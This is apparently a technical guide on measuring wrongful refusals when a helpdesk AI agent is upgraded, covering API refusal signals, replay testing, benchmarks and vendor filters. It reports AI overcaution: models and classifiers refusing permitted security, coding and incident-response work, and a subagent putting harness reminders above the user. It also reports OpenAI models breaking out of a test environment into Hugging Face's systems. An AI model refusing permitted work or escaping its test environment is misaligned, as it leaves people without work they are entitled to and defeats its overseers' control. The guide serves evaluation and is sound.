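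The easiest form of refusal to miss is a tool call that the agent leaves out without saying so. Suppose an employee who has passed the identity check asks for a password reset, and the agent gives friendly advice about choosing a strong password but never calls the password tool. The reply contains no refusal, but testers can find these cases by comparing the tool calls that each task requires with the harness's log. A missing call doesn't prove that the agent was unwilling, since the new model may have chosen a worse way to do the task or the harness may have failed to offer the tool.

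Language models classify replies better than phrase searches do. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written rules for classifying replies, and it agreed with human coders on whether the model had complied in 95 of 100 cases. It was less reliable at recognising a useful substitute inside a refusal, where it matched the coders 83 per cent of the time. The researchers told it to classify replies by what they delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and then refuse. A language model judging an agent therefore needs the tool log as well as the text.

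An error rate of 5 per cent is still high for the helpdesk. Over 300 must-complete tasks, it would produce about 15 wrong labels, as many as the new model's wrong refusals in the invented example. Ordinary helpdesk replies may be easier to label than replies to harmful requests, but a person should still read every reply that the judge labels a refusal and a sample of the others.

The judge model can also refuse. GPT-5.5 declined to classify 0.5 per cent of the replies because of their content, and a judge that reads hundreds of malicious emails may refuse more often. Test software that treats everything except "refused" as a pass would record the judge's refusals as completed work.

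### What Anthropic's API returns

The remaining form is a stop by the vendor's safety classifier. The API labels these stops, which should make them the easiest form to detect, but most monitoring software doesn't check the label. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns HTTP 200, the code for success, and puts "refusal" in the "stop_reason" field, which normally records why the model finished writing. Anthropic points out that monitoring that counts errors misses these stops.

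A second field, "stop_details", holds a category and a human-readable explanation. Anthropic advises against having software parse the explanation, because its wording can change. The five categories listed earlier appear there as "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms". The category can also be null (empty) when the refusal fits none of these. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent, so software should check "stop_reason" and not wait for a category to appear.

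Anthropic charges for a request stopped before any output if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for "cyber" or "general_harms" stops at that stage, which suggests that false positives are more common there, although Anthropic publishes no rates alongside this billing rule. For a helpdesk that reads phishing emails, a "cyber" stop on a legitimate task is quite likely to be a false positive.

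A "reasoning_extraction" stop usually comes from the operator's own text. Many operators have told their models to write out their reasoning before answering, or have put a "reasoning" field in a form that the model fills in. The instruction may be in the system prompt or a tool description, where it is easy to overlook. If the new model has this classifier and the old one didn't, an instruction that worked for a year can trigger stops as soon as the operator upgrades. Anthropic advises changing the prompt.

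Anthropic tells operators to discard the partial output as incomplete when a classifier stops a reply midway. That output can include a tool call, so a harness that runs tool calls as they arrive may already have acted on it. Operators also have to remove the refused turn from the conversation, because Anthropic says the API will otherwise keep refusing. If the turn stays in, an employee who forwards one troublesome email could then have an unrelated question about a printer refused.

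Three arrangements make these stops harder to see:

- Batch processing, in which software submits many requests together and collects the results later, is a natural way to run 500 test cases. A refused item comes back marked "succeeded", so a test program that counts successes by that label will report no refusals at all.
- In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted harness, a refused turn can carry the stop reason "end_turn", which normally means that the model finished. Software has to check "stop_details" too, and that can also be null on a refused turn.
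- A classifier can stop a subagent separately from the main agent. Until November 2026, Claude Code's instructions after safeguards stopped a subagent led the main agent to do the work itself. Anthropic (2026) then changed them, so that the main agent now retries with a narrower request or tells the user. Under the old instructions, a finished task could conceal a refusal, and only a count of individual model calls would have shown it.

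A refusal that the model writes itself carries none of these signals. Anthropic lists it as a standard text response, so it looks like any other answer to the operator's software. An operator who counts only "refusal" stops is measuring the classifier and learns nothing about the model's training. A "refusal" stop shows that the classifier acted, but not whether it reacted to the user's request or to something the harness or operator added. Requests that fail Anthropic's input or copyright checks produce a third kind of response, an error with a code in the 400s.

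### What OpenAI and Google return

According to OpenAI's reference, a message in the Responses API can contain a part labelled "refusal", separate from ordinary text, which holds the model's explanation. A model can also decline within ordinary text or by leaving out a tool call, so testers who check only for the "refusal" part can miss some refusals. When a filter cuts a response short, the response has the status "incomplete" and the reason "content_filter", with no category.

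These stops are hard to trace because of the missing category. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a research agent whose runs sometimes ended this way, although he says the files it fetched contained nothing objectionable. He could find no record of what had triggered the filter.

A content-filter stop can also look like a programming fault. Operators often ask a model to reply in JSON, a strict format that other software can read, but a filtered reply can arrive in plain English instead. A simulation by veeceey (2026), who proposed a fix to OpenAI's Python library, reproduced this fault after another user had met it in production. When it happens, the operator's software reports that it could not read the reply, and a programmer may waste time looking for a bug.

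Some of OpenAI's measures apply to a person or a whole organisation instead of a single request. If traffic looks like suspicious cyber activity and exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to some models, and requests then return the error "cyber_policy". Operators can attach an anonymous identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI withdraw access for that user alone. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, which would make the helpdesk appear to be down.

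The tests need an identifier of their own, because running the must-refuse set under a real employee's identifier could lock that employee out. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence policy violation blocks the identifier from OpenAI's models, and the company cannot currently unblock individual identifiers.

Google's Gemini API uses different fields again. It returns a block reason when a filter stops the prompt and a finish reason of "SAFETY" when a filter stops the reply. An operator who switches vendors has to rewrite the code that detects refusals.

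### Replaying the request

Once the company has found a refusal, it can trace the layer responsible by resending the request and changing one thing at a time. This requires the full request that the harness sent, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, earlier messages and any reminders, because what the employee typed may be a small part of it. If the harness doesn't log these requests, a program that records the traffic between the harness and the API will show the full text.

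The raw response is also worth saving, because the details of a refusal are hard to reconstruct a week later. When OpenAI repeatedly blocks harmless work, it asks customers for the exact safety message, the model, the product, the time with its time zone and the request ID.

The company then runs the request on both the old and new models in three setups: the harness with guardrails on, the harness with guardrails off, and the bare API. On the bare API, the tester sends only the task and the material it needs, such as the forwarded email and a one-line request for a verdict. Tools should be dummies, because a live password tool with its guardrails off could reset a real user's password.

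Four of the six combinations usually identify the cause:

| Old model, full agent | New model, bare API | New model, harness without guardrails | New model, full agent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes | Declines in text | Declines in text | Declines in text | The new model's training |
| Completes | Classifier stop | Classifier stop | Classifier stop | The vendor's classifier, reacting to the task itself |
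| Completes | Completes | Classifier stop | Classifier stop | The vendor's classifier, reacting to text that the harness or operator adds |
| Completes | Completes | Declines in text | Declines in text | The new model interpreting the added text differently |
| Completes | Completes | Completes | Blocked | A guardrail, reacting to the new model's wording or tool calls |
| Declines | Completes | Declines | Declines | The added text, probably because somebody changed it after approval |

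The tester needs the other two combinations, the old model on the bare API and the old model without guardrails, mainly when the old model also refuses. If the added text caused the refusal, the tester can remove half of it, run the request again, and keep halving until one passage remains.

Each combination needs several runs. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) sent one prompt to GPT-5.1 Chat 20 times over the API at temperature 0, the setting meant to make replies as repeatable as possible. The model refused 6 times in November 2025 and 3 times in February 2026. At a refusal rate of 30 per cent, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of showing no refusal, and it takes 9 runs to reach a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of 15 per cent, it takes 19 runs.

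The replay must also use the same account settings and the same route as the live agent. OpenAI applies additional checks to individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, and its responses include which cyber access programme applied. A request that passes on a developer's ordinary account may therefore fail in production. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors, after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those obtained through the vendors' own APIs.

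Automatic retries on a second model should be off during the replay, because otherwise the tester may be reading another model's answer. Some products also switch models on their own, so the test record should include the name of the model that answered. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting some flagged requests in Codex, its programming agent, and at first only a test version of the command-line program told users when this had happened.

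Guardrails that log their decisions save some of this work. For example, since October 2026 the gateway through which companies can run Claude Code has been able to record which Amazon Bedrock guardrail filters a request triggered, but not the text that triggered them.

In the invented example, suppose the company replays the new model's 15 wrong refusals. Seven are classifier stops marked "cyber" that also occur on the bare API, and two are refusals in the model's own words that occur there too. Five happen only when the company's standing instructions are included, and one comes from a guardrail that doesn't recognise the new model's report format. The company can probably fix these last six itself by rewriting its instructions and its guardrail. It cannot change the classifier, so it may need a second model for the seven requests the classifier stops.

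### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In April 2026, users of Claude Code began reporting that subagents read ordinary files and then refused to edit them. This looks like a new model interpreting old harness text differently, but the published evidence is not enough to prove it.

The best-known report is issue 49363 on Claude Code's public bug tracker, which rentierdigital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* recounts. The user ran five subagents in parallel on one proposed code change, with the same model and prompt. Three refused and two finished the work. One that refused explained that reminders from the harness outranked the user's instructions. Three refusals in five are compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 95 per cent, so the report establishes that the problem existed but gives very little evidence of how common it was.

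The reminder was attached to the result of every file read. In rentierdigital's version, it says that the file may contain malware, tells the model to analyse it and alert the user if it is malware, and ends with "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." Users obtained this wording by intercepting the traffic or having subagents recite their instructions, and a recited text may not be exact. A human reader would assume that the last sentence applies only to malware. The blogger's theory is that Opus 4.6 also applied it only to malware, while Opus 4.7, which Anthropic advertised as following instructions more literally, applied it to every file.

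Two other reports fit this theory. In *Regression*, a Hacker News thread, a user of Claude Managed Agents describes agents that checked a file, confirmed it was not malware, and then stopped anyway because they took the reminder to forbid any change to the code. He was charged for those sessions. Bolt, a product for building software with AI, reported that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether normal code was malicious and sometimes failed to finish the task. Bolt recommended switching to Opus 4.6 or a Sonnet model while it worked on a fix, which suggests the older model did not have the problem in the same harness. It called the behaviour a formatting issue and didn't say whether its product used a similar reminder.

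But by rentierdigital's own account, Anthropic had marked an earlier report of the problem as fixed in Claude Code 2.1.92, which came out before Opus 4.7. If so, some refusals predated Opus 4.7, and the switch to a more literal model can't explain them all. Anthropic also changed Claude Code's system prompt at about the time it released Opus 4.7, to make the model less wordy, so users who compared April's behaviour with March's were seeing the effects of two changes at once.

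The official fix doesn't settle the cause either. The fix in version 2.1.117, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April, concerns subagents that run on a different model from the main agent. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* doesn't mention issue 49363. The five subagents in that issue all ran on one model, but it is unclear whether the main agent used a different one. rentierdigital concedes that Anthropic has not confirmed the theory and that a classifier may also have been involved.

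The replay procedure could have settled most of this. A tester would take one captured request that ended in a refusal and run it on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with and without the reminder, perhaps 20 times each. If only Opus 4.7 with the reminder refused, the theory would be right. None of these reports includes this comparison.

The old model may not be a reliable control, however, because its safeguards may also have changed. rentierdigital cites another user whose authorised security work ran on Opus 4.6 on 15 April but failed on the same model on 17 April, the day after Opus 4.7 came out. The user believed that Anthropic had applied the new model's safeguards to the old one. This is only one account, but it is a reason to keep the replies saved when the old model was approved. Without them, a refusal on both models today looks like a problem that was always there.

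An operator's own instructions can cause the same problem. For example, the helpdesk's standing instructions might say that forwarded attachments may be dangerous, that the agent should warn the employee if one is, and that it must not describe their contents. The old model might apply the last part only to dangerous attachments, while a more literal one stops describing any attachment at all. rentierdigital advises putting the condition before the prohibition in the same sentence, which is easy to try during the replay.

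### The same model on the web and over the API

Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific reliability of several statements from 0 to 100 and to reply with only a number. The main statement was ethnonationalist pseudo-science about migration and genetics. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate it in all 15 runs on Anthropic's website. The stated reason was that a score would lend scientific credibility to contested claims about human populations. Over the API, the same model rated it 25 in all 20 runs.

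A difference of 15 out of 15 against 0 out of 20 isn't due to chance. If the website was serving the same model, something outside the model caused the difference, and the researchers couldn't see what it was. A classifier is unlikely to have stopped the responses, because the model gave reasons for refusing in its own words. A more plausible cause is the system prompt that Anthropic adds on its website, which also raised Opus 5's over-refusal rate in Anthropic's own tests. The API runs also used temperature 0, and website users can't set the temperature.

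The API can be stricter than the website. The researchers recorded intermittent refusals from GPT-5.1 Chat over the API but none on the web.

Scarso and colleagues also argue that both refusals disappeared in the next version of each model. That holds for GPT, since GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of its 20 API runs. The evidence for Claude is weaker because they tested Opus 4.5 only over the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. The next version they tested on the web was Opus 4.6, which no longer refused, so it is unclear which release removed the refusal.

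Many people first test a new model by trying a few requests on the vendor's website. Even if someone at the helpdesk company pastes a phishing email into claude.ai and the new model examines it, the helpdesk agent may still refuse the same email.

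## Testing for legitimate work that the new model refuses

Every refusal in the must-complete set points to an error, but the number of errors the set catches depends on the tasks it includes. If the helpdesk company filled the set with 300 questions about printers, both models would probably score close to 100 per cent, and the company would learn about the phishing refusals from its employees after the switch.

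### Building the set from the agent's own logs

The best source of test tasks is the log of work that the old model completed. Invented test questions tend to be short and tidy, while real requests come with long email threads, pasted error messages and irrelevant details, any of which can trigger a refusal. For each task, the company should therefore save the whole request that the harness sent, along with the files, the tool results and a note of what a finished job contains.

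Logs also contain personal details and sometimes working passwords, which somebody has to replace with invented ones. The alarming material should stay as it is. A phishing email without its malicious link and threats is safer to store, but it no longer tests whether the model will refuse. Restricting access to the test set is a better precaution than removing this material.

A random sample of the log would represent the traffic fairly, but it might contain few examples of the work most at risk, which is work that looks dangerous to anyone who doesn't know who is asking or why:

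| Field | Legitimate task | What it resembles out of context |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Examining a phishing email that an employee forwarded | Writing a phishing email |
| Medicine | Checking at what dose two drugs become dangerous together | Planning a poisoning |
| Chemistry | Listing which chemicals in a storeroom must not mix | Making a toxic gas |
| Law | Summarising threatening messages for a court case | Writing threats |
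| Fraud | Describing how a scam works, for a warning to bank customers | Running the scam |

The company should sort the log by type of task, sample more of these types than their share of the traffic, and record the shares so that it can correct for the oversampling later. It needs a fair number of each type because a small sample can miss refusals. If the new model refuses none of 40 phishing tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 100 tasks and no refusals, the upper limit falls to 3 per cent.

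Logs also miss requests that employees have stopped making. If the old model always declined to explain what a malicious attachment does, people will have stopped asking, and the log won't show that they still need the explanation. The company can find some of these requests by asking staff what they have given up on and by looking for conversations that ended with a human doing the job. Anthropic's test of how often Opus 5's classifiers block defensive security work probably has the same weakness. It used real traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which already had cyber filters, so users who had taken their security work elsewhere would be missing from the sample.

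Someone with authority also has to confirm that each task is legitimate, which can be difficult. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. In late October 2026, Claude Code began declining this work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. Anthropic later confirmed the limits, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The developer objected that a blanket rule can't distinguish piracy from commissioned work. A commenter replied that unless the clients held the rights, the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port. Owning a copy of a game doesn't confer the rights to it, and no test can settle whether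 a client holds them. An operator should leave a disputed case out of the must-complete set until a lawyer has reviewed it, because otherwise a correct refusal may count as an error.

The same developer noticed that Claude kept doing the work after the rule had reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when asked to check whether the rule affected the projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. A commenter suggested that the project's memory or its Git history (the record of changes to the code) was carrying the refusal forward. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is easy to guard against. Every test should start with an empty memory and a clean copy of the files, and testers shouldn't discuss restrictions with the agent in a session they intend to score.

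Finally, the company should hold back perhaps a third of each type of task and run those only after its instructions are final. If it rewrites the instructions until all 300 tasks pass, the score will be a poor guide to how the model handles new requests. The held-back tasks give a fairer estimate.

### What public over-refusal tests contribute

The best-known ready-made tests for over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, including an especially hard subset of about 1,000. A language model produced the prompts by rewriting harmful requests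 into harmless ones, and other models checked the results.

These tests take little effort to run and cover subjects that an operator may not have thought about. Because everybody uses the same prompts, operators can also make rough comparisons between vendors. An operator can also borrow XSTest's method and write a forbidden twin for each legitimate task that looks risky. The twin of "examine this phishing email" would be a request to improve the email so that more people fall for it, and it belongs in the must-refuse set.

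Public tests can't replace the operator's own, though. Like the vendor's prompts in a system card, they consist of single questions, and their mix of topics doesn't reflect what the agent's users ask for. They have also been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

An operator who uses XSTest or OR-Bench should run it through the live API and count classifier stops as refusals. The refusal rates in the Opus 5 system card leave out the classifiers. By that measure, Claude Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01 per cent of benign prompts over the API, the lowest rate of the five models compared, yet many users complained after its launch that it would do hardly any security work.

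### Counting what the helpdesk lost

The invented helpdesk company runs its 300 must-complete tasks on both models. The old model completes 291, declines six and gets three wrong. The new one completes 285 and declines the other 15. A drop from 97 to 95 per cent looks like a small price for a better model, but the totals don't show whether the same tasks failed. Matching the results task by task does:

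| | New model completes | New model doesn't complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model completes** | 279 | 12 |
| **Old model doesn't complete** | 6 | 3 |

The new model failed 12 tasks that the old one completed, and completed 6 that the old one failed. Over the whole set, this difference could easily be luck. If the two models were equally good, the 18 tasks on which they differ would split 12 to 6, or more unevenly, about 24 per cent of the time.

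But ten of the 12 lost tasks are among the 40 phishing analyses, and none of the six gained tasks is. A split of ten to nothing would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The company had marked phishing as risky before it ran the tests, so it didn't pick the worst of dozens of categories after seeing the results.

The set also gives phishing too little weight. The company spread the tasks over many kinds of request, so phishing makes up 13 per cent of the set but 30 per cent of real traffic. The new model lost 10 of the 40 phishing tasks, or 25 per cent, which is equivalent to 7.5 per cent of all requests given phishing's share of traffic. On the other 260 tasks, it lost two and gained six, a net gain of about one point when weighted by traffic. Completed work therefore falls by about 6 points, compared with 2 in the headline figure. The gains also go to other people, not to the employees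 whose phishing reports go unanswered.

Forty tasks are too few for a precise figure. Ten losses out of 40 are compatible with a true loss of 14 to 40 per cent, which would be 4 to 12 per cent of all requests. The easiest way to narrow this range would be to add phishing tasks from the log. The company should also run every task several times on both models. Rerunning only the failures would bias the comparison in the new model's favour, because its score could only go up.

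The vendor's classifier stopped eight of the ten lost phishing tasks, and the model itself declined the other two. One of the eight stops happens only when the request includes the company's standing instructions. The other seven also happen on the bare API, so to understand them the company has to look at what the vendor is trying to block.

### Why Anthropic tightened its filters, and where it loosened them

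When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it was making available to only a few organisations. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.7 launch announcement that it wanted to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Classifiers would block requests that indicated prohibited or high-risk security uses, and what Anthropic learned from them would help it release models as capable as Mythos more widely. It had also experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability.

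Users soon complained about the new model's refusals. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* cites The Register, a technology news site, which counted reports on Claude Code's public bug tracker of usage-policy blocks on apparently harmless content. The number of reports had risen steeply since October 2025 and passed 30 in April 2026. One user couldn't get Claude to process prompts in Russian.

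The count can't show how often the filter was wrong, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests went through without trouble, and because one angry report encourages others. The rise also began six months before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new classifiers can't explain all of it.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could see more of the traffic. In a thread on its forum, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply that appears to come from its staff describes Opus 4.7's filters as noticeably stricter than Opus 4.6's. The reply adds that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code, but gives no figures. In another thread, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user reported blocks on trivial edits such as changing a setting from true to false, and found that they became more frequent as he repeated the same prompt. That would fit Anthropic's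 warning that the API keeps refusing if a refused turn stays in the conversation, but the user doesn't mention whether all the attempts were in one conversation.

Claude Fable 5 came out in June with broader filters. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about extracting Claude's abilities to train a rival model, went to the older Opus 4.8. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected reactions from people who build cryptocurrency software, where a flaw in the code can cost users their money. One developer complained that Fable 5 wouldn't look at his code. Another wrote that the model's intelligence was irrelevant if all of his queries went "straight into a trash bin". A biologist reported that the model switched to Opus 4.8 when she merely greeted it.

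Anthropic told users that most biology and chemistry requests were going to Opus 4.8 for the time being because its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When it apologised for hiding a separate restriction on AI development work, it similarly told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the classifiers to new threats. Users were still complaining about blocked programming work when Fable 5 returned to the market after the US government lifted export restrictions on it, according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*.

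In July, with Opus 5, Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It reasoned that finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software, so programmers who can do it will publish fewer flaws. It continued to block searches of compiled programs, although it concedes that some people have innocent reasons for doing so.

The best evidence for having such filters is how quickly the models' hacking abilities grew. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts, and its immediate successor, Opus 5, succeeded in 131. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a foothold inside. These results come from tests without the safeguards. The increase in ability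 helps explain why a routine upgrade brought a stricter filter.

The filter's design explains some of its mistakes. On Opus 5, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two verdicts together decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by other AI models, and gave extra weight to long agent tasks because those could cause large-scale abuse. A helpdesk agent that works through attack emails all day may look more like those examples than a person asking a single question does.

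A filter also can't determine who owns a system. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the blogger techtipsy recounts asking Claude Code in November 2026 to look for security flaws in a product he was responsible for. It found one, which took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy, as in force since 12 November, explicitly doesn't prohibit security research on systems that you own or operate. The policy also makes clear that a block doesn't in itself mean that the user broke a rule. The blogger's work was therefore probably allowed, and the filter stopped it because a request to find weaknesses reads much the same whoever sends it.

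His broader objection is that criminals use models without safeguards instead of applying for permission, so the filters mainly hold back people who follow the rules. This is reasonable, but it shows only that filters can't stop every attacker. Whether they slow down the dangerous ones depends on how far open-weight models lag behind in writing attacks, which the critics don't measure.

### The investigation that Claude wouldn't help with

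The most serious reported case of 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI models taking part in a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions using leading models over commercial APIs. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

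Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model the blogger used, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen login details in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face reports finishing in hours what would usually have taken days.

In August, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published a commentary on the case. The investigation was Hugging Face's, though the commentary can give the impression that Claude refused to help Talos. Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden on defenders, who have to do the work by hand after each refusal while attackers keep using models that don't refuse. Talos also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay, and its account of how fast the analysis went suggests that any delay was short. But few companies could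 have switched so quickly, since Hugging Face runs open-weight models as its business.

Talos wants organisations to control the safeguards on the models they use for defence. Hugging Face more modestly advised defenders to have their own capable model tested and ready before an incident, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

As the case shows, a task can belong in the must-complete set even if it is rare. A serious break-in may happen only once every few years, so it will hardly appear in a log of ordinary traffic, but a refusal during one could do more harm than a year of refusals to handle phishing reports. The helpdesk company could add a few tasks based on an old incident or an exercise, such as working out which employees opened a malicious attachment, and report the results separately from the traffic-weighted score.

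Talos also advises organisations to start by auditing their refusal rate. This is sensible if they count wrongful refusals and sort them by type of work. The helpdesk's overall refusal rate, which included forbidden requests, rose by only one percentage point.

### Rewording, stating the purpose and applying for access

The company can rewrite its standing instructions straight away. This should remove the one classifier stop that they cause, and it may help with the two refusals in the model's own words. For example, the instructions could ask for a verdict and the reasons for it, which is closer to what the employee needs than an explanation of how the attack works. Sensitive words seem to matter. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, mentions a study in which models declined requests with sensitive terms noticeably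 more often, even when the tasks were legitimate and defensive.

Rewording can't do much about the other seven stops, because the alarming words are in the phishing email, which the agent has to read. The company should also not let the agent automatically rephrase a blocked request until one version gets through. Anthropic tests its filters with an automated attacker that tries a new approach each time it is blocked, so an agent doing the same could look like an attack. The company should instead rewrite the instructions once, check them on the test sets and leave them alone.

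Another option is to tell the model why the work is legitimate. Cornelißen recommends this because he thinks a request that describes your own project and a defensive aim is more likely to succeed than a terse order to find flaws, but he gives no test results. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports contrary evidence from a small experiment on four models of an earlier generation. The researcher gave the models 100 harmful queries with their context and asked them to rewrite each one as a safe paraphrase, three times. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" raised refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave worse or partial answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

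The experiment shows that stating a purpose can help or backfire, but it tested only one phrase on one unusual task, and a sentence about a company helpdesk may work quite differently. The company should therefore run each of its 40 phishing tasks several times with the sentence and several times without it. It should do the same with the must-refuse set, since anyone who wants a phishing email can claim to work in security.

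The remaining remedy is verified access, in which the vendor relaxes its filters for customers who prove who they are and what they do. This addresses the filter's main limitation, because the vendor judges the customer as well as the text. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers security operations, malware analysis and incident response. The other two are for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test systems. Even at the highest level, Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

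The conditions are considerable, even for Defense Access:

- The company must verify its identity with its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work.
- It must let Anthropic retain its data, with narrow exceptions, so that Anthropic can watch for misuse. For a helpdesk, that means employees' emails.
- It must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the API) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys are no longer allowed at all, so a harness that has used the same key for years will need changes.
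- The approval covers only work on the company's own systems. A firm that runs a helpdesk for other businesses needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and those for the next level within two weeks, though the latter are taking longer because of high demand. The blogger objected to the wait, the loss of any exemption from data retention, the requirement to provide a passport or identity card, and the possibility of still being rejected. In an earlier version of the programme's terms, Anthropic wrote that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

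Approval can also fail to take effect because of how accounts are set up. It applies to one organisation account, and Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its API account as separate organisations. An administrator then has to turn on access for a specific workspace, which can't be the default one. A mix-up of this kind might explain a complaint, relayed by SC Media, that the API didn't recognise an exemption Anthropic had already approved. An exemption may also not carry over to a new model, because the three levels start with newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while the earlier single level covered models up to Opus 5. Operators should therefore check that their exemption covers the new model before switching.

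Anthropic says a company doesn't need the programme for everyday work such as triaging security alerts. Examining forwarded phishing emails sounds very similar, so the helpdesk company has good grounds to report the seven stops as errors while it decides whether to apply.

| Remedy | Lost phishing tasks it might recover, out of ten | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the standing instructions | One classifier stop, and perhaps the two refusals by the model | A few hours' work, then a rerun of all three test sets |
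| Stating the purpose | Unknown until tested, and it may lose others | People with bad intentions can state the same purpose |
| Verified access | The seven stops that also occur on the bare API | Identity checks, data retention, new key handling, and a wait of days |

If rewording recovers one task and verified access recovers all seven stopped tasks, two of the 40 phishing tasks are still lost. That is 5 per cent of phishing work, and the loss across all requests falls from 7.5 to 1.5 per cent. If Anthropic rejects the application, or the company decides it can't let a vendor keep its employees' emails, those seven tasks will still be stopped and the company will need a fallback model for them. Whether or not it gets access, the company has to rerun the whole must-complete set afterwards, from the same workspace and with the same kind of key as the live agent.

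## Testing for requests that the new model no longer declines

The must-refuse set tests for the opposite error, in which the agent does something the company forbids. The company can only test rules that are written down, so it starts by going through its content policy sentence by sentence.

### From policy sentences to test cases

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe a method for turning any written policy into tests. They copy each rule word for word, drop any that a single reply or tool call couldn't break, and write four requests for each remaining rule. One request asks for the forbidden thing directly, one places it inside a realistic task, one is close to the edge of the rule, and one puts the model under pressure. They then freeze the set so that every model gets the same requests.

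The second step removes many rules. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 candidate rules from 11 public documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and part of the EU's AI Act. By majority vote, a panel of three language models classified 489 of them as rules an AI assistant could break. The share was 68 per cent for the vendors' documents but 25 per cent for financial conduct regulations, which mostly bind the firm. A helpdesk's policy will also have rules that don't bind the agent. For example, no request to the agent can test a rule that the IT department must delete tickets after two years. A person should check the removed rules, because a human expert confirmed about 94 per cent of the panel's choices from vendor documents but only half of those from analytical reports.

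For each remaining rule, the company notes what would stop a breach. Code can enforce some rules. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, which either block a call while some condition holds or block it until one does. The helpdesk's identity check is of the second kind. Rules about what the agent may say rarely fit either pattern, so they depend on a guardrail that scans the text or on the model alone. In the invented example, the result looks like this:

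| Rule | What enforces it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Don't reset the password of somebody else's account | Only the model, until the company corrects the password tool | 30 |
| Don't disclose another employee's ticket | Only the model | 24 |
| Don't advise anyone to switch off security software | Only the model | 20 |
| Don't write or improve a phishing email | The model and the vendor's safety classifier | 26 |
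| Don't repeat a password found in an old ticket | A guardrail that scans replies | 12 |
| Don't grant administrator rights | Code, because the agent has no tool for it | 8 |

The company first writes test cases for the rules that only the model enforces, because an upgrade can change how well the agent follows them even if the company changes nothing else. A few cases are enough to confirm that a rule enforced in code still works. The company leaves requests for fake phishing emails for staff training out of the test set until someone decides whether the policy allows them.

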